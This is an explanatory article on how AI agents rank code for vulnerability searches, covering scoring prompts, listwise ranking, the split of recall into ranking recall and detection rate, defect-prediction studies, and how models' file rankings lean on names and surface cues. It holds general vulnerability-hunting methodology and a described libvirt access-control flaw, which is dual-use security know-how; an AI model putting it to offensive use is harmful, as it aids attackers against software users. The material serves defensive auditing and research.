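# How AI agents choose where to search for faults, and what they miss

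## How AI agents decide where to look first

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. It opens files, runs programs, reads the output and picks its next step. In 2026 software companies began to use such agents on a large scale to search programs for bugs, especially vulnerabilities, which are bugs an attacker can use to break a security rule. These programs are often enormous. Firefox, Mozilla's web browser, has tens of thousands of files and tens of millions of lines of code, according to Lenny's Newsletter. Most searches don't have the budget to study every file closely, so a person or a program has to rank the files and start with those most likely to contain bugs.

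The search space is everything the agent could examine, whether files, functions or behaviours to test. The ranking is the order in which the agent plans to examine it, which may be written down or only implicit in the sequence of files the agent opens. The cut-off is the point in the ranking where the budget runs out or someone stops the search, and code below that point is called low-ranked code. Coverage is the share of the search space that the agent examined. It means little without the depth of the examination, since an agent can skim a file in seconds or spend hours on it. The agent's bug reports describe only what it found above the cut-off, so people who receive them learn nothing about the code below it.

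### Scoring every file from 1 to 5

Anthropic described one such ranking in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model with unusual skill at computer security. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain the procedure in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They put the program and its source code in a container, an isolated computing environment with no Internet connection, then ask Claude to score each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to have interesting bugs. A file that scores 1 has nothing that could contain a vulnerability; it might only define constants. A file that scores 5 might parse raw data from the Internet or handle user logins.

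Separate agents then each focus on a different file, starting with the files most likely to contain bugs and working down the list. An agent reads the code, guesses at a flaw, and runs the program to test the guess. It then either reports a bug with a working demonstration or states that it found none. A final agent reads each report and filters out real but trivial bugs. Giving each agent its own file lets many copies run at once and makes it less likely that hundreds of them will report the same bug.

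Carlini and colleagues made about a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for under $20,000. The most serious result was a 27-year-old flaw that lets a remote attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that answers over TCP, the protocol behind most Internet traffic, and the runs produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the TCP flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it, so the fair figure is the cost of the whole search. They also made several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a library for decoding video, for roughly $10,000.

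Carlini and colleagues say that the agents go down the list, and that ranking the files takes the place of processing literally every one, but they do not say that the agents skip files with low scores. Their description fits both a search that stops partway through the files scored 5 and one that reaches the files scored 2. The thousand runs on OpenBSD do not show how far the search went, because they could be one look at each of a thousand files or ten looks at each of a hundred. What such a search misses depends on where it stopped, and Carlini and colleagues give no cut-off for OpenBSD.

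A count of findings by file score would help a great deal in judging how many vulnerabilities an early cut-off would miss. It would show whether agents kept finding a few in files scored 2 or had read hundreds of those files and found none. Anthropic's published counts aren't broken down by file score. The public dashboard on which Anthropic (2026) tracks its findings has filters for severity and date of discovery, but not for file score. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) lists the fields in each finding's record, which include the project, the version of the code and the location of the bug, but no file score.

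Once Anthropic discloses a bug's location, an outsider could partly fix this by running a similar scoring prompt on the same version of the code. Doing this for each disclosed bug would show how the known bugs are distributed across the scores. It would not show how many files with each score the agents had read, so if no bugs were reported in files scored 2, those files might have no bugs or the agents might not have read them.

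Mozilla's search of Firefox is similar, but people are more involved in choosing targets. It runs on a harness, the software around a model that hands out tasks, stores results and controls what runs next. Each job gets one target file. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that a mix of human judgement and automated signals determines which files and functions the system examines. The search helped Mozilla ship fixes for 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month through 2025. Mozilla writes that latent bugs remain in Firefox.

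### The forms a ranking takes

Scoring each item on its own, as Anthropic does, is the simplest way to build a ranking. It needs one judgement per file, and the judgements can run in parallel, but scores bunch at the top. Caleb Gross, a security researcher who spoke about ranking at the Offensive AI Con conference in October 2025, pointed to the standard severity scale for published vulnerabilities, on which more than 200 entries that year already had the maximum score of 10. A five-point scale for files can have the same problem. If 4,000 files in a project get a 5 and the budget covers 1,000 runs, which of those files the agents read depends on how the tied files are ordered, which could be alphabetical.

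Giving each file more than one score can break the ties, but the order can then depend on how the scores are combined. Mozilla uses a model as a judge, and ChatPRD's *Use an LLM as a Security Judge to Prioritize Codebase Analysis* turns the method into a template. The judge gives each file two scores out of ten, one for how likely it is to contain a given type of flaw and one for how easily an outsider could reach the code, for example from a web page. A script then sorts the files, but the template leaves open how to combine the scores. A file with 9 for likelihood and 2 for access ranks above a file with 5 for both if the script adds the scores (11 against 10), but below it if the script multiplies them (18 against 25). ChatPRD also warns that the judge may score files by their alarming names, or rank a critical path too low because its file looks ordinary.

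Neither Anthropic nor Mozilla gives an accuracy figure for its model's file scores, so it is hard to say how far to trust them. The nearest evidence concerns a related judgement, the severity of bugs already found. Carlini and colleagues report that expert contractors agreed exactly with Claude's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. Later ratings agreed less often. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* looks at 27 findings that had received official vulnerability identifiers by May 2026. The final severity differed from the model's in 14 of them, and in 13 of those the model had rated the bug too high. One bug that it called critical turned out to need a privileged internal credential that few attackers would hold. Such facts depend on how people deploy the software and are hard to learn from source code. A score for how exposed a file is also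 depends on them, so the files that a model overrates or underrates may well be those whose exposure depends on factors outside the code.

A different approach is to compare items with one another. Asking a model which of two files is the more dangerous avoids the bunching, but the number of questions explodes: 3,000 items make about 4.5 million pairs. A sorting algorithm needs far fewer comparisons, though Gross notes that one inconsistent answer early on can throw off the final order. He prefers listwise ranking, in which the model puts a small batch of items in order. His tool, Raink, works as follows:

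- It shuffles the items, splits them into batches of about ten, and asks the model to order each batch.
- It reshuffles and repeats, so that each item meets different neighbours, and keeps track of which items tend to come out on top.
- It looks for the point where the curve of relevance bends sharply, drops the items below the bend, and starts again with the rest.

One pass over 3,000 items takes 300 calls to the model, and ten passes take 3,000, which is cheap. Gross has used the tool on about 3,000 subsystems of the Linux kernel. In another test, he gave it about 1,500 functions changed in an update to a firewall's operating system, along with a vague public notice about the flaw the update fixed, and the tool found the right function. This is a good result, but the problem is easier than an open search, where no notice describes the bug in advance.

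The bend in the curve is also a cut-off, set where the model's estimate of relevance drops, and nobody has checked that the items below it are free of faults. Gross judges his rankings by whether the top items are the ones he would have wanted to see, and if they are not, he adjusts the prompt until they are. This makes sense for automating an expert's instinct, but it cannot reveal where the instinct is wrong, because each adjustment moves the ranking closer to what the expert already believed.

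A ranking can also take the form of a plan that divides the search into tasks. The plan often starts from a threat model, a statement of who might attack the software, by what route, and which inputs the software can trust. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announces tools for security teams, including one that maps a codebase, identifies likely targets of attack and sets the model's priorities to match. *使用大语言模型保障源代码安全* (roughly, "securing source code with large language models"), a guide on TraeAI, recommends using the threat model to partition the code, prioritise targets and skip whatever is out of scope. This means some code is excluded before any agent reads it. If the threat model treats configuration files as trusted but an attacker can write to them, the search leaves out that route. Because the assumption is written down, however, a reviewer can dispute it.

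Search tasks can be divided by type of bug as well as by file. The security company Tenable describes a harness with fifty specialized agents, each of which looks for one class of attack. With this approach, each item in the ranking pairs a place in the code with a type of bug. One agent may search a file for memory errors while no agent reads it for faulty permission checks, and a record that lists the file only as "examined" would not show that this second search never happened.

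Finally, some agents get a program and a general instruction, and choose for themselves which files to open. The order in which they open files serves as an unwritten ranking. Tenable found that an ordinary coding agent tends to pursue a single hypothesis to the end, and that on a complex service it fills its context window (the text a model can process at once) with a map of the architecture, which leaves little room for searching for faults. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works in large codebases* similarly states that free search works best when the model starts with enough context to direct its search.

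Sun and Meng (2026), in *DREA*, built a system that uses this behaviour. A strong model, the planner, examines one function, forms a hypothesis about how it might be vulnerable, and requests evidence. A cheaper model, the explorer, searches the code and returns what it finds. The planner then revises its hypothesis and requests more evidence, typically for about ten rounds. In one Python library, the function that published a draft did check the user's permission, but the system had to read the neighbouring functions to find that the check was not tied to the particular draft. On 100 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions, the method raised the share of pairs judged correctly from 19–26% to 30–42%, depending on the planner. Letting the hypothesis guide the reading therefore helps, but it also means that the agent never opens a file that no hypothesis points to, and only a log of what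 it opened would reveal the omission. The system is also given its starting function, so it does not choose where to look first.

Agents that choose where to search can find faults in places that a fixed list leaves out. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports on a group of 45 agents that chose where to search in 15 open-source projects. About half of the 266 vulnerabilities they found were outside the core directories that the experimenters had told a comparison group to search.

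### Two ways to miss a bug

Recall is the share of all existing bugs that a search finds. Precision is the share of reported bugs that are real, so when it is high, people waste little time checking false reports. A search can have high precision and low recall. For example, an agent that reports only one bug, which is real, has perfect precision, but its recall is low if the code contains many others.

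Recall itself has two parts. Ranking recall is the share of all bugs that lie above the cut-off, whether or not the agent then notices them. The detection rate is the chance that the agent notices a bug once it has examined the code that contains it. Write B for the number of bugs in the program, A for the number above the cut-off and F for the number found. Then:

recall = F / B = (A / B) × (F / A) = ranking recall × detection rate

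A cancels, so the equation holds by definition if every bug found is in code the agent examined. In practice, an agent working on one file will follow a function call into another, so the cut-off has to be based on the code that agents read closely. The list of assigned files only approximates this. The detection rate also includes the effect of the filter at the end of Anthropic's procedure, because a bug that one agent notices and a later agent rejects never reaches the overseer.

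If a program has 100 bugs, 80 of them above the cut-off, and the agents notice 60% of those 80, they find 48 bugs, so recall is 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%. They read past 32 of the bugs they miss and never read the code around the other 20. From the 48 bugs found, the overseer cannot tell whether the agents searched this way, read all the code and noticed 48% of the bugs, or read code containing only half of the bugs and noticed nearly all of that half.

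For the 32 bugs that agents read past, an overseer can use a stronger model, run the agents over the same files again, or prompt them to look for another class of flaw. These remedies don't help with the other 20, because even a perfect detector would find only 80 bugs with the same ranking and cut-off. Finding those 20 requires changing the ranking, moving the cut-off, or sending agents into low-ranked code.

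People rank files because reading them takes effort, and that effort also affects when to move on to the low-ranked ones. Suppose that 80 of 100 bugs are in the 200 top-ranked files and the other 20 are in the remaining 800, that every file takes the same effort to read, and that each pass finds 60% of the bugs still left. After one pass over the top 200 files, a second would find about 19 more bugs, or one for every 10 files. A first pass over the 800 low-ranked files would find 12, or one for every 67 files. But each further pass over the top files finds fewer bugs: the third finds one for every 26 files, the fourth one for every 65, and the fifth one for every 163. Reading the low-ranked files is therefore about as productive as a fourth pass over the top files, and more productive than a fifth.

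The calculation also overstates the benefit of rereading a file, because it assumes that each reading misses bugs at random. Copies of one model will probably miss many of the same bugs, which would make low-ranked code worth reading sooner than the calculation suggests.

### Why confirmed findings do not measure recall

Project Glasswing, the programme in which Anthropic and about 50 partners use Mythos Preview to secure important software, has produced the largest public set of figures on such a search. Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. The scan had produced 23,019 candidates by 22 May 2026, according to Help Net Security. Anthropic counts every distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude produces as a candidate, before anyone sorts them. Outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 candidates and judged 1,726 (90.8%) to be real.

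This high figure measures precision, and only among the candidates that the firms reviewed. Help Net Security reports that Echo, a software supply chain company, cautioned that those 1,900 were unlikely to be a random sample. According to Anthropic's dashboard, the programme gives priority to critical and high-severity findings, which supports Echo's caution. Precision among the other 21,119 candidates could be higher or lower.

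If the same 90.8% held for all the candidates, which is a generous assumption, the search would have found about 20,900 real vulnerabilities. Recall would then be 84% if the scanned projects contain 25,000 vulnerabilities in all, but about 10% if they contain 200,000. The counts of candidates, reviews and confirmations would be the same in both cases, because they include only what agents reported. The confirmed bugs therefore set a minimum for the total number of vulnerabilities but no maximum.

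Such figures can obscure even the number of projects searched. Help Net Security writes that Anthropic pointed the model at 281 projects, but in the dashboard figures given by eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags*, 281 is the number of projects whose maintainers received reports. That count excludes the projects that Anthropic scanned without reporting anything, which are the ones where an overseer would most like to know how much the agents read.

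Further review has since made the precision estimate more reliable. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic counted 37,966 candidates from its various Claude models. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. Reviewing the rest would establish the precision of the whole search but not its recall, because bugs that the agents overlooked or never came near produce no candidates to review.

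## Where bugs sit in software, and how well they have been predicted

Confirmed findings put no upper limit on how many bugs a search missed, so an overseer needs another way to estimate how many lie in low-ranked code. Decades of research on defect prediction provide one. Researchers count the bugs that testers and users have reported in each part of a program, then check whether something measurable in advance, such as the length of the code or how often programmers had changed it, would have shown where those bugs were. *Software Metrics and Risk* (Fenton and Neil, 1999) traces this research to a 1971 paper by Akiyama, who tried to predict the density of bugs in a module, or unit of code, from its number of lines.

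The rankings in these studies come from statistical models or from hindsight, and an AI agent may do better or worse. The studies are still useful to someone overseeing an agent, because the way bugs are distributed limits what any ranking can achieve. If a program's bugs are spread evenly across its code, no agent can find most of them by reading a fifth of it.

### How concentrated bugs are

A common rule of thumb is that 80% of a program's bugs are in 20% of its modules. Boehm and Basili, in *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List*, add that about half of all modules have no defects. If the rule holds, an agent that searched only the right 20% of modules would still miss at least a fifth of the bugs.

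Three studies of telecommunications software tested the rule. *Quantitative analysis of faults and failures in a complex software system* (Fenton and Ohlsson, 2000) sampled 140 modules from one release of a telephone switching system and 246 from the next. *A replicated quantitative analysis of fault distributions in complex software systems* (Andersson and Runeson, 2007) repeated the analysis on three consumer products. *A Second Replicated Quantitative Analysis of Fault Distributions in Complex Software Systems* (Galinac Grbac, Runeson and Huljenić, 2013) repeated it on five successive releases of Ericsson's software for mobile switching centres, each with 1,523 to 5,369 bugs.

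All three teams ranked the modules by the number of bugs that testers had found in them before release. The top 20% of modules contained 60% of those bugs in the original study, 63% to 70% in the first replication and 63% to 80% in the second. Because the teams already had the bug counts, these figures are the highest that any ranking made in advance could have reached. A search limited to 20% of the modules would therefore have missed at least 20% to 40% of the bugs, depending on the data set.

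The ceiling for a whole program may be somewhat higher. Galinac Grbac and colleagues included only new or modified modules with reported bugs, between 71 and 302 per release, although the product has more than 1,000 modules. If modules without reported bugs were added, the top 20% would contain more modules, including more of the buggy ones.

The last few bugs take the most searching to find. In the five Ericsson releases, 80% of the bugs found after release were in modules that made up 22% to 43% of the code. Finding all of them would have meant searching modules that made up 50% to 92% of the code. Both ranges assume perfect hindsight about which modules to read.

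Most earlier tests of the rule came from the telephone industry, whose exchange software is unusual. Walkinshaw and Minku (2018), in *Are 20% of Files Responsible for 80% of Defects?*, therefore examined 100 active GitHub projects, which used eleven main programming languages. They counted a change as a bug fix if its description contained the words "bug" and "fix", and they checked 500 such changes by hand. On average, the 20% of files fixed most often were involved in about 80% of the fixes.

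That matches the rule only if a fix that touches three files counts as three bugs. Most fixes touched several files, and fewer than half of the files changed alongside a top-20% file were also in the top 20%. When Walkinshaw and Minku counted every file that those fixes touched, it took 32% of the files to account for 80% of the fixes in the median project, and 47% or more in a quarter of the projects.

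A search that gives each agent one file can miss bugs that span two. Suppose a login page passes unchecked text to a database helper. An agent might notice the flaw from either file, or might need to read both. If it needs both and only the login page ranks above the cut-off, the agent can't find the bug unless it follows the call to the helper. Recall based on the highest-ranked file in each fix would still count that bug as within reach.

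### Long files hold more code as well as more bugs

Counting files can make a ranking look better than it is, because files differ in length. If a program has 100 files of 5,000 lines and 900 files of 500 lines, with one bug per 1,000 lines throughout, the long files contain 500 of the 950 bugs. A ranking that puts the long files first has 53% of the bugs in its top 10% of files, but those files also contain 53% of the code. Reading the same number of lines at random would cover just as many bugs on average. A fair comparison between rankings therefore counts bugs per line inspected.

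The concentration in the telecommunications studies passes this test. The 20% of modules with the most bugs before release made up 30% of the code in the original study and between 23% and 39% in the replications. These shares and the shares of bugs given above imply that the top modules had about 3 to 13 times as many bugs per line as the rest. Size alone does not explain this difference, though some of it is luck, because ranking modules by past bugs favors those that had more bugs by chance.

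Size is also a weak guide to which modules have the most bugs. In the five Ericsson releases, the correlation between a module's length and its number of bugs ranged from 0.06 to 0.37, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Across their 100 projects, Walkinshaw and Minku found that bugs had a correlation of 0.4 with length and 0.6 with churn, the number of changes to a file. Fewer than half of the longest 20% of files were among the 20% that programmers fixed most often, compared with between half and three-quarters of the 20% with the most churn. Graves, Karr and colleagues (1998), in *Predicting fault incidence using software change history*, had also found that the number of past changes predicted bugs better than length did in a large, long-lived system.

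A ranking that favours long files can lower the number of bugs found per line. In four of the five Ericsson releases, modules of more than 20,000 lines had the lowest density, about 0.5 to 1 bug per 1,000 lines, while modules under 5,000 lines had 3.4 to 4.8. In the other release, the largest modules had the highest density, and Galinac Grbac and colleagues see no regular pattern overall. Their sample also inflates the density for small modules because it leaves out modules without bugs. Any 500-line module in the sample therefore has at least 2 bugs per 1,000 lines.

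An AI agent's run on a 10,000-line file likewise costs more than a run on a 200-line file, or else covers each line less closely. To compare claims about the top 10% of files in two rankings, an overseer needs to know how many lines those files contain and how much the agents spent reading them.

### When past bugs point the wrong way

Many rankings use a program's bug history, on the theory that code that has failed before will fail again. Fenton and Ohlsson's results contradicted this theory. In the first release they studied, 93% of the bugs testers found before release were in modules that had no bugs afterwards, and in the next release, 77% were.

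In the first release, all of the bugs found after release were in 10% of the modules, which made up 12% of the code. Those modules had accounted for only 7% of the bugs found before release, less than their size would suggest. An agent that started with the modules with the most past bugs would have spent most of its effort on code where users later found no bugs.

Fenton and Neil offer two explanations. Testers may have worked hardest on certain modules, found many bugs there and removed them. Users also report bugs only in code they run, so a module that nobody uses seems perfect however many bugs it contains. To show how these causes interact, Fenton and Neil built a Bayesian network, a model that links uncertain quantities by probabilities and updates its estimates of the others when one becomes known. In one example, testers put a lot of effort into a complex module and find 30 to 40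 bugs. The model predicts that about 13 more remain, and that users who run the module a moderate amount will find about 5 of them. Some of the probabilities came from expert judgement, so these numbers are illustrative rather than measured.

The gap between 13 and 5 matters for a security search because bugs that users never encounter don't appear in any record of failures, but an attacker can deliberately run code that ordinary users seldom touch.

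Both replications contradicted Fenton and Ohlsson, finding most of the earlier bugs in modules that also had later ones. Modules without later bugs had contained only 13% to 36% of the earlier bugs in Andersson and Runeson's three projects, and 2% to 26% in the five Ericsson releases. Differences in how long each team counted later bugs don't explain the disagreement. Fenton and Ohlsson counted bugs from the first year of operation, Andersson and Runeson from the first months, and Galinac Grbac and colleagues only from tests at the customer's site. Over a longer period, more modules should have a later bug, which should lower the percentage, but the original study had the longest period and the highest percentages.

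Testing effort remains a plausible explanation, though none of the three teams had data on it. Galinac Grbac and colleagues cite supporting evidence from Wu and colleagues. In one project, the 38.4% of modules that had not seemed prone to bugs in testing contained 94.4% of the bugs found in the field. A later project with the same developers and tools did not repeat the pattern, and Wu and colleagues attributed this to differences in review and testing effort.

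Past vulnerabilities can also be a misleading guide to where others are. *Predicting Vulnerable Software Components* (Neuhaus, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2007) found that Mozilla components with a single past vulnerability were generally unlikely to have more. Components whose imports or function calls resembled those of vulnerable components were more likely to be vulnerable.

Past bugs more often help than hinder prediction. Besides the two replications, Galinac Grbac and colleagues cite work on Eclipse, an open-source programming tool, in which the correlation between a file's bugs before and after release was 0.91. But a bug list is hard to interpret without knowing how the code was tested. A long list marks difficult code if testers spread their effort evenly, but code they have already cleaned if they worked on a few modules until they could find nothing more. An overseer who receives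 a ranking based on bug history should therefore find out where the testers spent their time.

AI searches could make this problem worse. When agents find hundreds of bugs in the top-ranked files and engineers fix them, those files end up with the longest histories of bug fixes in the project. A later ranking based on past fixes would put the same files at the top, and the next agents would search them again.

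### Vulnerabilities are harder to predict than ordinary bugs

Vulnerabilities are rare compared with other bugs, so a statistical model has few examples to learn from. *Searching for a Needle in a Haystack* (Zimmermann, Nagappan and Williams, 2010) studied Windows Vista, which had more than 40 million lines of code and only 66 publicly recorded vulnerabilities by April 2009. The study examined binaries, which are compiled files that can each combine many source files, and counted a binary as vulnerable if Microsoft had changed it in a security update after release.

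They measured each binary's size, complexity, churn, test coverage and dependencies on other binaries, and how Microsoft had organised the people who worked on it. Every measure correlated only weakly with the number of vulnerabilities. The strongest correlation was 0.29, for the number of edits, and the correlation for the number of engineers who had worked on the binary and then left the company was 0.27. A language model that scores a file from its text alone is given neither number. An overseer can check whether the harness also gives the model the file's change history.

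Zimmermann and colleagues then trained a model on two-thirds of the binaries and tested it on the other third, using 100 random splits. With the best groups of measures, typically two out of three binaries the model flagged were vulnerable. Recall was much lower. With all the measures combined, the model flagged only about 20% of the vulnerable binaries.

That figure depends on the cut-off. The model flagged a binary only if it put the chance of a vulnerability at 50% or more, which is a high threshold when so few binaries have one, and a lower threshold could miss fewer than 80% of the vulnerable binaries. When Zimmermann and colleagues sorted the binaries by estimated risk, the top one was vulnerable in 63% to 84% of trials, depending on the measures used, and 42% to 62% of the top ten were vulnerable. They report these hit rates only for the first 20 places, so the rates don't show how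 many vulnerable binaries were far down the list.

Recall doubled to 40%, with precision of 60%, when the model used the names of the other binaries that each binary depended on. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that these names reveal what a binary does. Programs that connect to the Internet, for example, share certain dependencies and face more attacks. Under Anthropic's prompt, a language model makes a similar judgement when it gives a high score to files that parse data from the Internet. The Vista result is therefore mildly encouraging for rankings by language models.

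Other models trade recall against precision. *Improving Vulnerability Inspection Efficiency Using Active Learning* (Yu, Theisen and colleagues, 2018) reviews several, including work by Hovsepyan and colleagues, who achieved 71% precision but 27% recall, and by Shin and colleagues, who reached 83% recall with precision as low as 5%.

At 5% precision, someone must read twenty flagged files for each vulnerable one. That would be poor for an alarm but tolerable for a search. Yu and colleagues count 271 files with known vulnerabilities among 28,750 C and C++ files in Firefox. A model with 83% recall and 5% precision on those files would flag about 4,500 (16%), including 225 of the vulnerable ones. The other 46 would be among some 24,000 unflagged files, about one in every 530. Shin and colleagues' recall and precision figures come from different data, so this calculation only illustrates the trade-off.

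The Firefox numbers also show why concentration means less when bugs are rare. All the known vulnerabilities are in under 1% of the files, but a few hundred vulnerabilities could occupy at most a few per cent of 28,750 files, even if they were scattered at random. The 80:20 rule doesn't help when vulnerabilities are this rare, and finding them efficiently depends on whether a ranking can identify the right files in advance.

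A history of crashes is one of the most successful predictors. When a program crashes, it can save a stack trace, a list of the functions that were running at the time. If code appears in users' crash reports, outside input can reach it and disrupt it, so the reports roughly indicate where an attacker could get in. *Approximating Attack Surfaces with Stack Traces* (2015) describes a trial of this method on Windows 8, and Yu and colleagues report a later trial on Firefox. The method separates files that appear in crash traces from those that don't, but it can't rank the files in the second group.

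Models rank code less accurately when they were trained on a different project. Yu and colleagues cite tests by Walden and colleagues, who trained models on one program's vulnerabilities and applied them to another program. They also found that models based on the words in the code performed better than models based on measures such as size and complexity. A language model also works from the words, and it has learned about vulnerabilities mainly from other people's programs. When it ranks a company's private code, the results for transfer between projects are probably a better guide to its accuracy than the results for models trained on the project's own history.

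The following table lists the results that include how much of a program lay above a cut-off. The last column is the average number of known vulnerabilities per file, binary or component above the cut-off, divided by the average below it.

| Program and unit | Basis of the ranking | Share above cut-off | Known vulnerabilities above | Known vulnerabilities below | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
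| Cisco system, components (cited by Zimmermann and colleagues) | Tool warnings, churn, size and bugs found in inspections | 18.6% | 75.6% | 24.4% | 14 |
| Firefox, files (cited by Yu and colleagues) | Crash reports | 15.8% | 73.6% | 26.4% | 15 |
| Windows 8, binaries (*Approximating Attack Surfaces with Stack Traces*) | Crash reports | 48.4% | 94.6% | 5.4% | 19 |
| Transfer between projects, files (cited by Yu and colleagues) | Model trained on a different program | 36% | 70% | 30% | 4 |
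| Transfer between projects, files (cited by Yu and colleagues) | Model trained on a different program | 49% | 66% | 34% | 2 |

A reasonable starting estimate is that if a search uses a ranking suited to the project and stops after a sixth to a fifth of the files, about a quarter of the known vulnerabilities will be in the files it hasn't read. With a ranking from elsewhere, a third might remain even after the search has read half the files. The table counts files, binaries or components regardless of their length, so some of the density of vulnerabilities above each cut-off may reflect longer code.

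### A clean record may mean that nobody looked

All these estimates rely on records of known bugs, in which a file counts as clean if nobody has found a bug in it. Yu and colleagues took their 271 vulnerable files from Mozilla's security advisories and bug reports up to 21 November 2017, and treated every other file as free of vulnerabilities. Mozilla fixed hundreds of security bugs in April 2026. If any of them date from before the 2017 cutoff, they may well have been in files that the data set counts as clean.

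The records can also make a file look more faulty than it is. Walkinshaw and Minku suspect that many of the most frequently fixed files aren't especially faulty, but that other files depend on them, so programmers have to adjust them whenever they fix a bug elsewhere. Walkinshaw and Minku had not yet tested this, but if it is right, a model trained on fixes partly learns which files many others depend on.

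Researchers spend more time searching code they already consider dangerous, so the bugs they find are concentrated there. If people had searched every part of a program equally well, the known bugs would have the same distribution as the full set, and the missing ones would have little effect on a comparison of rankings.

Suppose a program has 200 vulnerabilities, 100 in its network code and 100 in its configuration tools. Researchers have studied the network code for years and found 50 of its vulnerabilities, but they have barely looked at the configuration tools and have found only 5 there. A model ranks all the network code first, and the cut-off falls between the network code and the configuration tools. This ranking has a recall of 91% on the 55 known vulnerabilities, although its true ranking recall is 50%. The reverse ranking, with the cut-off at the same boundary, also has a true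 ranking recall of 50%, but its recall on the known vulnerabilities is 9%.

The size of the error depends on how much better people have searched the code above the cut-off. Write R for the ranking recall measured on known bugs. Write k for the share of bugs already found above the cut-off, divided by the share already found below it. In the example, k is 50% divided by 5%, or 10. Then:

true ranking recall = R / (R + k × (1 − R))

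If k is 1, the measured figure is correct. For the crash-based ranking of Firefox, R is 73.6%. The true figure would be about 48% if k were 3, meaning that people had found three times as large a share of the bugs in files with crashes as in other files, and about 22% if k were 10. Calculating k exactly would require knowing how many bugs nobody has found. For this ranking, k is probably above 1, because engineers investigate crashes and so read the code that causes them. The estimate that a quarter of vulnerabilities lie below the cut-off is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

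When k is below 1, the error goes the other way. An agent that prioritizes neglected code will score badly on known bugs even if that code contains many unknown ones. Developers who choose between prompts or models by their scores on known bugs will therefore tend to pick the one whose ranking most resembles past searches.

Language models are likely to favor the places where people have already looked for bugs. They learn from public text, including vulnerability reports and advice about which kinds of code are dangerous, and the people who wrote that text had looked mostly in those places. The models will therefore tend to rank network parsers and login code among the most likely places to find bugs. Those are sensible places to start, but we would expect such a model to score well on known bugs whether or not the neglected code also contains bugs.

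Anthropic's group of 45 agents found bugs outside the expected places, but the experimenters' choice of core directories is only a stand-in for where people had searched before. A more direct test would compare the bugs that agents found in one version of a program with the bugs that people had reported in the same version, by file length, age and number of past changes. If the bugs that agents found were mostly in short, old files that programmers rarely change, that would suggest such files contain more bugs than people's reports had indicated.

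## Which bugs a model's ranking tends to leave out

Lists of known bugs can't show what a ranking leaves out if nobody has searched the low-ranked code. Researchers can also run experiments in which they change a file's name, a prompt or a model and see how the results change. Few of these experiments measured the ranking in an open-ended search, and most gave the model a bug report or code already known to be faulty, so applying their results to an open-ended search takes some inference.

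### Flaws in code that looks routine

A scoring prompt like Anthropic's, which favours files that parse Internet data or handle logins, will probably undervalue code that looks routine and is dangerous only because it breaks a rule that appears elsewhere in the program.

*Antaeus* (Armillotta, Romandini and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw of this kind, CVE-2020-10701, in libvirt, a library for managing virtual machines. The flaw is in a function that sets how long libvirt waits for replies from a helper program inside a virtual machine. The function checks that the caller has named a valid virtual machine, looks up the connection, passes the new waiting time to the relevant driver and reports any error. Every line is correct, but libvirt lets some clients connect with read-only access, and the function doesn't check for this. A read-only client can therefore set the waiting time to zero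 and cause a denial of service. Comparable libvirt functions contain the missing check, which takes one line.

The function parses no outside data and handles no passwords, and its code doesn't show that changing a waiting time requires write permission. A model using a prompt like Anthropic's would probably give the function a low score, though nobody has published such a score. The whole file could score higher if other functions in it look more dangerous.

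Armillotta and colleagues asked a model to rank functions by a different criterion, relevance to access control, and the libvirt function was among the 250 it kept out of 12,882. They gave the model only each function's name, its inputs and the names of the functions it calls, so the word "Set" in this function's name may have helped. A second ranking of libvirt, for information leaks, kept only 15 of 5,400 functions. An overseer therefore needs to know the ranking criterion as well as which code ranked low. Armillotta and colleagues acknowledge that their ranking can still miss code whose relevance isn't evident from its name, its structure or the functions it calls.

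A model can miss the flaw even when the function ranks high. Claude Opus 4.7 missed it in all three runs when it read the function alone, and found it in all three when it also had the surrounding code and a project summary. GPT-5.4 found it every time from the function alone. It may have inferred the rule from the code, or remembered libvirt's conventions or the published flaw.

Surface cues can also make dangerous code look safe. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection*, Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues (2026) tested six models on four WordPress plugins, each with one known vulnerability. One plugin, Responsive Lightbox, escapes text from visitors, which normally stops an attacker from inserting a script, but then alters the escaped text in a way that makes the attack possible again. No model found this flaw in 90 runs. According to the logs, the models that examined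 the code took the escaping as proof that it was safe. Neef and colleagues suggest that the models also missed the flaw because it matters only if the site's owner turns on an optional setting. The study tested detection rather than ranking, but a model that ranks files would probably place this one lower because of the same escaping call.

### How much depends on names

File names are the easiest cue for a model to use, since it can rank a list of paths without opening a file. In *What File-Level Hits Hide in Bug Localization*, Chen, Lao and colleagues (2026) tested how far rankings depend on them. Their models received a bug report and ranked files by how likely they were to need a change. One model, a version of Qwen2.5-14B trained for the task, saw each file's path and up to 50 of its opening lines. It put a correct file first about 21 percentage points less often when the researchers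 replaced the paths with plausible ones from unrelated projects, and about 16 points less often when they used meaningless codes instead.

They also swapped the paths of the correct file and one other file, leaving the code in place. In 63% to 80% of the cases the model had previously got right, it now ranked the other file first, which had the correct file's path. Real renames did much less harm. Showing a renamed file under its oldest recorded path lowered the score by 3.5 points.

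Good results with ordinary file names can hide a model's dependence on those names. Chen, Lao and colleagues trained one model with the opening lines of code and another without them. With the original file paths, the model trained with code ranked a correct file first in 57.0% of cases, and the model trained without it did so in 55.7%. When meaningless strings replaced the paths, the figures were 39.7% and 0.3%.

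Agents that could search the code and open whole files varied widely in how often their first choice was a correct file. The table shows this figure for each system, out of 193 bug reports.

| System | Original paths | Meaningless codes |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-6.1-sol with tools for searching and reading | 188 | 188 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with the same tools | 142 | 92 |
| Moatless, which relies on repeated code searches (GPT-4o) | 143 | 131 |
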